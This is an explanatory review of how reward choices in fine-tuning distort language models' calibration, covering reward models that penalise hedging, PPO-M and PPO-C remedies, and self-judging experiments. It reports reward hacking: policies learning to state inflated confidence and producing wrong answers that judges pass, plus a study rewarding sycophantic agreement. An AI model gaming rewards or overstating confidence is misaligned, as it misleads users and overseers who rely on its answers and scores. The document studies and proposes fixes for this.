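# How the choice of reward distorts fine-tuned language models: overconfidence, terse answers and loss of calibration

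## Rewards, confidence and calibration: the background

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. During reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, an automatic procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, the reward stands in for people's preferences. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats RLHF as one part of a wider toolkit that now includes training on problems whose answers a program can check.

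No reward covers everything a developer would like from a model. One common omission is calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) report in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that models fresh from pretraining are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that later training tends to damage this even while accuracy improves. They explain that "[t]raining optimizes what we measure". In the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures, although OpenAI's report on the older GPT-4 did include one.

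### How a reward changes a model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing what to write, and they call one complete response a rollout. In a training step, the policy produces several rollouts for a prompt, which differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Each rollout gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from it, roughly the reward to expect on this prompt, and the result is the rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect on them.

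Rewards come from several sources. A reward model is a second network that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of responses to give higher scores to the kind they prefer. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade a response, sometimes with access to the correct answer. Developers can check answers in mathematics or trivia against an answer key, and code against a set of tests. In these cases they usually use a correctness-only reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". For long factual prose, they can use a fact checker, a program that splits the response into separate claims and looks for evidence on each.

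Algorithms differ mostly in where they get the baseline. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains an additional network to predict the reward and limits how far one update can move the policy. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) skips the loop altogether and adjusts the model directly on pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), now the standard choice for problems with checkable answers, takes its baseline from the rollouts themselves. For a group of G rollouts on the same prompt, the advantage of rollout i is

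Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division by σ makes the estimate a biased one, as Bereket and Leskovec (2025) point out in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*.

Take a trivia question and four rollouts. One contains the right answer and the words "I am certain". Another contains a wrong answer and the same words. There is also a wrong answer with "possibly" in front of it, and a plain "I don't know". Under a correctness-only reward they score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each of the others has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The confident mistake, the hedged mistake and the admission of ignorance come out exactly level. (Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when it computes the standard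 deviation, which would give +1.5 and −0.5. The estimate does depend on that convention, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative training loss, notes.)

Now suppose the question is harder and all four rollouts score 0. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy learns nothing from this group, even if three of the rollouts were bluffs and one was an honest "I don't know". The same happens when all four answers are correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. They are common. If the policy gets a question right with probability p, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. At a 5% success rate, 81% of groups of four are silent. On Big-Math, a collection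 of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight.

### Stated confidence and token confidence

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in two main ways. Stated confidence is the probability of being right that the model writes in its answer, such as "I am 80% sure". Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, which researchers can read from the network's output without asking the model. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026), for example, measures it on multiple-choice questions by rescaling the model's scores for the letters A to D to add up to 1 and taking the largest. Users normally see only the text, and therefore only the stated confidence.

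Stated confidence and token confidence often differ. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token confidence. In English the two errors were about equal. Part of the reason seems to be how models produce the stated number. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that a model's internal activity just after the end of its answer accounts for 38% of the variation in stated confidence, over and above what the answer's token probabilities can explain. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found one direction in a model's activations that tracks how often it gets a question right and another that tracks the confidence it states. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below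 0.04. A model can therefore contain usable information about its own accuracy and still state a confidence that has little to do with it.

Confidence is also hard to measure because token confidence, the probability a model assigns to its answer, depends on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the token probabilities in different contexts, across five open models and four question sets. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the context changed whether token confidence or stated confidence was better calibrated. A finding that a reward ruins one kind of confidence therefore doesn't show what it does to the other, and comparisons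 between the two are hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of its answers that are correct equals that confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate, for example if it answers 30% of questions correctly and always states 30% confidence.

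The standard measures need only a confidence and an outcome for each answer. Here are ten invented answers, with outcomes marked 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
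| 8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, with each group weighted by its size. The five answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.6, a gap of 0.3. The five at 0.6 have an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.2. So ECE = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. Both gaps come from overconfidence, but ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. With real data, ECE also depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries between groups.

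**The Brier score** is the average of the last column, 3.05 / 10 = 0.305. Lower is better.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. For example, five right answers and five wrong ones make 25 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, the same confidence in 12 and lower confidence in 4, then AUROC = (9 + 12/2) / 25 = 0.60. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

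These measures can disagree. Suppose the model had stated 0.5 for all ten answers. Half of them are right, so ECE drops to 0, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because the stated confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is 0.25. If the model had instead stated 0.6 where it stated 0.9, and 0.4 where it stated 0.6, ECE would again be 0, but AUROC would stay at 0.60 because the order of the answers has not changed, and the Brier score would improve further to 0.24. A model can therefore have an ECE near zero even if its confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and AUROC can be good when the model is severely overconfident throughout.

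The Brier score behaves well here because it is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. The algebra is brief. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states c, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

and for a given p this is smallest at c = p. Plenty of reasonable-looking scores fail the test. Take the plain difference between confidence and outcome, without the squaring. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an expected difference of 0.48, while stating 1.0 gives 0.40, so exaggeration wins. That matters once a score becomes a training target, as it does when developers build a reward from the Brier score with its sign reversed.

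### Long answers and missing answers

A short biography may contain twenty claims, some true and some false, so it can't be graded simply as right or wrong. Factual precision is the share of a response's checkable claims that evidence supports, and detail level is the number of supported claims. If evidence supports 16 of the 20 claims, precision is 0.8 and the detail level is 16. Cutting the biography to its three safest sentences, with one supported claim in each, raises precision to 1.0 but lowers the detail level to 3. Measured by precision alone, the cut is an improvement. Stated confidence is harder to assess in long responses because one number can hardly cover twenty claims. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count open-ended text as the part of calibration research where the basic definitions are still unsettled.

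With short answers, a model can avoid errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". This involves a similar trade-off. If the model in the table had abstained on the five questions where it stated 0.6, its accuracy on the questions it answered would have risen from 0.5 to 0.6, but it would have given three right answers instead of five. Whether that makes it a better model depends on how harmful wrong answers are, and a correctness-only reward gives a wrong answer the same score as an abstention.

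### Behaviour that the reward leaves out

Training can change behaviour that the reward does not score, and it reinforces behaviour that correlates with reward, whether or not anyone intended it.

A reward for correctness alone does not constrain the confidence a model states. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward by two functions of the stated confidence c, with f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. Under a correctness-only reward, f(c) = 1 and g(c) = 0 for every c. A policy that is right with probability p therefore has an expected reward of p whether it states 10%, 99% or the true probability. Stated confidence can then drift as training changes the network in other ways.

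Developers often limit how far training changes a model by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model (it is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures the distance). It limits every kind of change, whether or not the reward scores it. But Lambert notes that these penalties have become less common as the field has moved towards checkable problems, and that many training recipes for reasoning models omit them.

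The push arises because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In the trivia example, the words "I am certain" gained as much from the right answer as the answer itself did, but they also lost some of that gain through the confident mistake. Their advantages sum to 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15, while "possibly" and "I don't know" each get −0.58. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update on a prompt points from the average wrong rollout towards the average right one, and its size is the group's standard deviation. Anything more frequent in the right rollouts therefore tends to become more likely. "I don't know" is never among the right rollouts, so under this reward it can only become less likely or, in a silent group, stay as likely as before.

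One group of four proves little. Over thousands of prompts, the confident mistakes might outweigh the confident successes, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do. If the idea is correct, scoring the missing behaviour should stop the drift, and changing which behaviours go with high reward should change what the model learns.

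## Reward models that prefer confident wording

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes two calibration charts, one for the pretrained model and one for the same model after post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. Both compare token confidence with accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. Researchers often cite these charts as evidence that RLHF damages calibration.

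The charts can't show which part of post-training did the damage. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and goes on to PPO against a reward model, and OpenAI published no chart for the steps in between. Token confidence might also have risen without any preference for confident wording. If RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β runs to its optimum, the policy's probability for a response y is proportional to

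π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model and r the reward. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, the reward model scores A one point higher, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy gives A 92%, although A is no more likely to be right than before.

The charts also leave out stated confidence, which may behave differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how language models express doubt, recounts an early finding that after RLHF, token confidence was less calibrated but numerical stated confidence was better calibrated. Researchers had to examine the reward models themselves to learn how RLHF affects the confidence that users read.

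### What reward models score highly

For each pair of responses that people have compared, reward-model training minimises

−log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r))

where R is the score, x the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score pulls ahead. If people tend to choose the firmer of two answers, the reward model will learn to score firmness.

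Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor responses that state high confidence. They took pairs of chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench, a collection for testing reward models, and added an instruction to end each response with a confidence from 0 to 10. Then they appended a random number to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. The reward model ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy of a response above the low-confidence copy for 97% of the chosen responses and 87% of the rejected ones. When the chosen responses had low confidence and the rejected ones had high confidence, ArmoRM picked the chosen response 41% of the time, down from 92%. Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO model that can also score responses, had a much weaker preference and favored the high-confidence copy about 60% of the time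 in both groups.

The 87% doesn't measure how often confident errors are rewarded, though, because a rejected response isn't necessarily wrong. For example, one RewardBench prompt is about how to detail a car, and the added instruction calls for confidence in the response's "accuracy or helpfulness".

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on questions with known answers, with confidence expressed in words instead of numbers. It compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..." for right and wrong answers. A sensible reward model would rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer to the plain one (higher is better). The last column shows how much less often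 the model picked the right answer over a plain wrong one when the right answer was hedged.

| Reward model | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 30.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% | 22.6 |
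| DeBERTa (2023) | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% | 9.4 |

Reward models penalized hedged wording in 19 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, and the exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA. A high rank on RewardBench2 doesn't rule out the penalty, since Skywork-Llama-8B led that leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it. The old DeBERTa model has the smallest penalty, but it scores close to chance on RewardBench2 and so had little accuracy to lose. The penalty also barely depends on whether the reward model can identify the right answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of the time on those it got wrong.

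Reward models seem mainly to penalize doubt, and emphatic wording may not raise the score. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements above those with words like "certainly", and gave negative scores to hedged ones. The survey attributes this to a dislike of uncertainty among the people whose preferences make up the training data. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem assertiveness bias and includes it among twelve biases in a benchmark for reward models and LLM judges. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, uses that part of the benchmark as one of its targets.

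### From the reward model to the policy

Suppose the policy produces the same answer twice, once with a confidence of 9 and once with a confidence of 3. If the reward model scores the first copy higher, PPO makes the 9 more likely. The policy would probably learn this quickly, because writing a larger number is much easier than finding a better answer.

Leng and colleagues first looked at models that other groups had trained. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, they compared two models with their versions before PPO or DPO. The earlier versions' stated confidence covered a range of values, while the later versions' was mostly near the top of the scale. Like the GPT-4 charts, this comparison can't isolate the reward model's effect.

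Leng and colleagues ran PPO on fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, using 20,480 prompts. In one run, no prompt asked for a confidence score, so the policy had little opportunity to exploit the reward model's preference for high confidence scores. Another run used the same reward model, but a quarter of the single-turn prompts (those with only one user message) asked for a score. Two further runs used the remedies, PPO-M and PPO-C.

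### PPO-M and PPO-C

PPO-M corrects the reward model before PPO begins. Leng and colleagues collected about 2,500 preference pairs from each of twelve public datasets, favouring pairs with a wide gap in quality where the data recorded one. They made two copies of each response, with a high confidence h and a low confidence l, and fine-tuned an existing reward model to minimise

−log σ(R(x, y_c, h) − R(x, y_c, l)) − log σ(R(x, y_r, l) − R(x, y_r, h))

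The first term of the loss rewards the model for preferring high confidence on chosen responses, and the second rewards it for preferring low confidence on rejected ones. The loss never compares a chosen response with a rejected one, so the model's ability to tell good responses from bad ones must come from its original training. The correction mostly preserved that ability. On unmodified RewardBench pairs, the Llama reward model picked the chosen response 83% of the time before the correction and 82% after it. The corrected model preferred high confidence on 38% of rejected responses, down from 94%. But the same figure for chosen responses also fell, from 97% to 64%, so the model now preferred low confidence on more than a third of the good responses.

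PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the arithmetic during PPO. When a response includes a confidence score, the procedure is:

1. Remove the confidence from the response and score what remains. Call this score r̂.
2. Update a running average Δ of such scores, giving the current batch a weight of 0.1 and the old average a weight of 0.9.
3. Rescale the stated confidence to a number s between 0 and 1.
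4. Use r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5) as the reward.

For example, let the running average be 2. A response that scores 3 gets a final reward of 3.8 if it states 90% confidence and 2.4 if it states 20%. For a response that scores 1, the same two confidences give 0.2 and 1.6. High confidence pays on responses above the average and costs on responses below it. (An earlier version of the method, in Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), scaled the adjustment by the size of the score itself, so the reward jumped as a response crossed the average.)

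PPO-C needs no answer key, but it relies on an above-average score meaning a good answer, which is doubtful for three reasons. First, the reward model may give a plausible mistake a high score, and PPO-C then reinforces both the mistake and the confidence expressed in it. Second, the running average mixes scores from different prompts, while the preference loss depends only on the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every response about cookery would leave that loss unchanged, but PPO-C would then train the policy to sound sure about cookery. Third, the average rises as the policy improves, so even a policy that is right 90% of the time will have many responses that score below its own average, and PPO-C will push their confidence down.

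Another problem with the formula is that the adjustment is linear in s, so the best confidence to state is always 0 or 1. If a response has a 60% chance of scoring one point above the average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below, stating 0.6 adds 0.04 to the expected reward, while stating 1.0 adds 0.20. PPO-C is therefore not a proper scoring rule, even with a perfect reward model. PPO-M has a similar problem because its training pairs contain only high and low confidence scores, never a 5.

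### What the training runs showed

Leng and colleagues tested the models' stated confidence on six question sets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), SciQ (science), CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), object counting, and four professional subjects from MMLU. Each model answered once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the results with reasoning, averaged over the six sets.

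| Training | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Llama accuracy | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC | Mistral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.348 | 0.570 | 58.3% | 0.342 | 0.570 | 61.8% |
| PPO | 0.298 | 0.579 | 64.4% | 0.337 | 0.557 | 63.4% |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.348 | 0.538 | 63.9% | 0.333 | 0.554 | 63.8% |
| PPO-M | 0.256 | 0.573 | 66.1% | 0.272 | 0.602 | 63.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.208 | 0.575 | 65.8% | 0.296 | 0.596 | 64.3% |

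Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but their ECE figures are mixed. Over both models and both ways of answering, ECE rose in 11 of 24 comparisons with the starting model and fell in 13. On GSM8K with reasoning, for example, Llama's ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 as its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. For a model that is overconfident throughout, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which would put Llama's confidence at 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after it. Its confidence was already close to the maximum, and its calibration improved because it got more answers right.

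The run with confidence requests is the better test of whether the reward model's bias reaches the policy. On Llama, training with these requests and the biased reward model gave higher ECE than plain PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons, and AUROC dropped. In object counting, AUROC was exactly 0.5, as it would be if the model stated the same confidence for every answer. On Mistral, ECE rose in only 6 of 12 comparisons, but Mistral was also trained with a lower learning rate and a stronger KL penalty, which limited how much its policy could change. The bias can therefore reach the policy, but the size of the effect depends on the training settings.

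PPO-C lowered ECE in all 24 comparisons with plain PPO, and PPO-M in 23. Neither remedy did much harm in other respects. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama scored 8.00 after PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. But Llama's AUROC hardly changed, so its lower ECE came from stating lower confidence in general. By the same calculation as before, Llama's average confidence on GSM8K after PPO-C was about 92%, while its accuracy was 76%. Mistral became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its AUROC of 0.60 is still weak.

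Applying the PPO-M loss to a Mistral model already trained with DPO gave the best separation. With reasoning, the model's average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66 and its ECE fell from 0.329 to 0.184. Ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs, without the confidence scores, lowered ECE to 0.241, so more than half of the ECE improvement came from the additional data.

Fein and colleagues tried a repair that requires no training. They took the difference between the reward model's average internal activations on hedged and plain answers as a "hedging" direction. They then subtracted the component along that direction from each response's activations before the reward model computed its score. The average accuracy penalty for hedging fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, while Skywork-Llama-8B's RewardBench2 accuracy went from 89.4% to 89.3%. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now preferred the plain version of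 a right answer 65% of the time when it ranked the question correctly and 34% when it didn't, which is the desired pattern.

A similar subtraction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence was less robust. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the label it preferred and whether its own choice was correct rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength, but fell to 0.01 at 1.5 times that strength. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy with the repaired reward models, so the effect on a policy's confidence is unknown.

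### Rewarding agreement and certain-sounding words

In April 2026, Sahoo wrote the bias into the reward by hand. In each training prompt, a user proposed a wrong answer to a trivia question and asked the model, Qwen3-8B, to agree. A response earned +1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting the user and +0.2 for doing neither. A second reward gave as much as 0.5 for using words and phrases from a list of eleven, including "certainly", "definitely" and "no doubt". After 750 steps of GRPO, Sahoo measured token confidence on 1,000 MMLU questions. ECE was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the model before fine-tuning and 0.099 for a control model trained on correct answers.

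The difference of 0.006 could easily be due to chance. When Sahoo randomly shuffled the two models' results, a gap at least that large appeared 38% of the time (p = 0.38). The 95% intervals were about 0.05 wide, and Sahoo estimates that detecting such a small difference would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. A rise as large as GPT-4's, 0.067, would probably have been visible. The experiment is evidence against a rapid collapse of token calibration under this reward, but it provides little evidence about a small decline.

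The training may also have been too weak to change much. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the user in two of three sampled prompts. In one, the user proposed "Keanu Reaves" as the painter of *The Dance Class*, and the model replied that Keanu Reeves is an actor and suggested Edgar Degas. Sahoo took the wrong answers from the correct answers to other questions, so some were easy to reject. With only four rollouts per prompt, all four may have contradicted the user in many groups, leaving the agreement reward with no difference between them to reinforce. Sahoo's evidence that training changed the policy is a rise in the training loss from 0.00007 to 0.016, which doesn't show how often the trained model agreed with a wrong answer.

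The choice of confidence measure matters even more. Training rewarded what the model wrote in conversation, but Sahoo measured the probabilities it gave the letters A to D on exam questions, before it had written anything and with no user pressing for agreement. A model could learn to tell a mistaken user "absolutely" without changing those probabilities. The null result is therefore compatible with the findings of Leng and colleagues, who measured the confidence that models state.

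Sahoo also tested whether matrix scaling, a correction applied after training, could repair the token probabilities. It multiplies the logarithms of the four letter probabilities by a 4 × 4 matrix, adds a constant to each, and converts the results back to probabilities. Sahoo fitted the 20 matrix entries and constants on 200 labelled questions and tested them on the other 800. ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042 for the model trained to agree, and to 0.037 for the control. Sahoo attributes the remaining gap of 0.005 to lasting damage from the reward. However, the untouched model had the worst ECE of the three after scaling, at 0.060, which is evidence against that interpretation. The gap to the control recurred at six of the seven sizes of fitting set that Sahoo tried, but all seven reused the same 1,000 questions, and the ECE of the model trained to agree varied between 0.042 and 0.077. Matrix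 scaling also corrects only the letter probabilities, so it would not stop a model from using phrases such as "no doubt" that it had learned in training.

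## Judges that score answers without knowing the correct one

Developers can also use an LLM judge to grade answers. If a question has no answer key, the judge grades from the question and response alone. In some training methods, one model writes answers, grades them and learns from its own grades, without any human labels. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether such grades stay accurate during training. Zhou kept an answer key hidden from both the judge and the training procedure, and used it only to check how many answers were right.

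### Training on the model's own verdicts

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and scored each answer between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. Zhou then paired passing and failing answers to the same question and used DPO to make the model more likely to write answers like the passing ones.

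Before training, the judge passed 71.6% of the model's answers to the 1,319 test questions, and 20.9% of the answers were right. After training, it passed 93.8% of the answers, and 20.2% of the answers were right, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. When Zhou continued training for five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy barely changed.

DPO alone doesn't explain the rise. When Zhou used the answer key to pick the pairs and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. In the matching run, which used the judge's verdicts to pick the pairs, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat.

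### Why low accuracy leaves room for inflation

Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the judge's true-positive rate (the share of right answers it passes) and f its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it passes). Then

pass rate = a · t + (1 − a) · f

With Zhou's figures, this gives

before training: 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716

after training: 0.202 × 0.965 + 0.798 × 0.906 = 0.918

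(The second result is a little below 0.938 because t and f come from the most conservative of the three runs.) The judge passed about 96% of right answers both before and after training, so the increase came from the wrong ones. The model gave roughly 1,050 wrong answers in each test, and the judge passed about 680 of them before training and 950 after.

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap between the judge and the truth:

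gap = (1 − a) · f − a · (1 − t)

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but pass, and the second is the share that are right but fail. The gap is largest, at 1 − a, when the judge passes every answer. At an accuracy of 0.209 the maximum is 0.791, and Zhou measured a gap of 0.735. No experiment could exceed this maximum, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, although Zhou calls the bound falsifiable. The informative result is that training brought the gap within 0.056 of the maximum.

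The headline figures, 94% against 20%, come from a model that Zhou deliberately weakened by making it reply in a fixed data format with its reasoning switched off. That is why it got only a fifth of the problems right. The same model got 93% of them right when Zhou later had it solve them as a judge. With normal reasoning, accuracy before training was between 76% and 88%, and the gap was only 0.086 to 0.125. On TruthfulQA, where the model was right 89% of the time, the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were correct.

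On a hard task, a judge can leave just as much room for inflated scores even without a handicap. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, with normal reasoning, write programs for 120 recent coding problems and grade them itself. For a single attempt, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the share of programs that passed hidden tests. When Zhou, without any training, selected the program the judge rated highest out of 16 attempts, the gap grew to 58.8 points, although the selected programs passed the tests hardly more often (29%, up from 27%).

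With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, inflation appeared in only three of five training runs. Zhou trained only with DPO, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that GRPO against judges that score without reasoning also ended in severe reward hacking. Using larger judges only delayed it.

### Asking other judges

If the policy had only learned one judge's quirks, a different judge should catch the errors. Zhou had other models grade the same answers, without any further training. The table shows the shares of wrong and right answers that each judge passed before and after the policy's training, in the most conservative run.

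| Judge | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | Right, before | Right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% | 74.9% | 63.8% |

The panel passed an answer only if all three judges passed it. It still let through 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over the three runs. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have passed 47% of them (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918).

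Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges passes 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Each judge then passes 50% of wrong answers. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would pass 12.5% of wrong answers. Because they all favor plausible answers, all three pass 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, this rises to 0.9³ = 72.9%.

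Zhou also tried the panel's verdict as the training reward, but the share of wrong answers that the panel passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share passed by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's grading prompt already instructed the judge to solve the problem independently. When Zhou used a stricter prompt, which instructed it to work out the solution before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain, the judge still passed 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer, after the words "My answer:", before comparing the two, and counted a pass only if they matched. The policy's answer stayed visible throughout. On the same 128 test questions, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. With a Llama judge, the same change reduced the rate to 3.5%.

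If a judge's own answer doesn't depend on the policy's, the judge can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. It therefore can't pass wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes, which was about 7% of the time here. The observed rate was 71.9%, ten times that, so Zhou concludes that seeing the policy's answer biased the judge towards it. But the judge may simply not have worked through the problem. The standard grading prompt listed the score before the explanation, and Zhou capped the reply at 256 tokens. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that had to find its own answer could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

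The remedy also works as a training reward. Zhou hid the policy's answer from the judge completely and rewarded the policy when its answer matched the judge's own. Over three runs, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward stopped inflating, but the policy's accuracy at arithmetic stayed about the same.

A bigger restriction is that the judge must be able to do the task. On the coding problems, having an 8B judge answer first reduced the gap for the best of 16 attempts from 0.378 to 0.227. With the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637. The arithmetic experiment avoided this problem because Zhou had weakened only the policy. A model at the real limit of its ability can't serve as a judge that is right 93% of the time. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out most long responses.

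### Convincing people

Zhou uses "more convincing" to mean that judges passed more of the wrong answers. The policy may have learned to hedge less, which would exploit the same preference for stated certainty that reward models have, but Zhou didn't measure confident wording. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average after training, and they combined a clean structure with faulty arithmetic. Added assurances are therefore an unlikely explanation, although a short answer can also sound certain because it is blunt.

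*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that LLM judges were biased against hedged answers. Human judges hardly reacted to hedging, and graded 87.0% of hedged answers correctly and 87.3% of plain ones. A policy that gets higher scores from an LLM judge by sounding sure therefore won't necessarily get higher scores from people.

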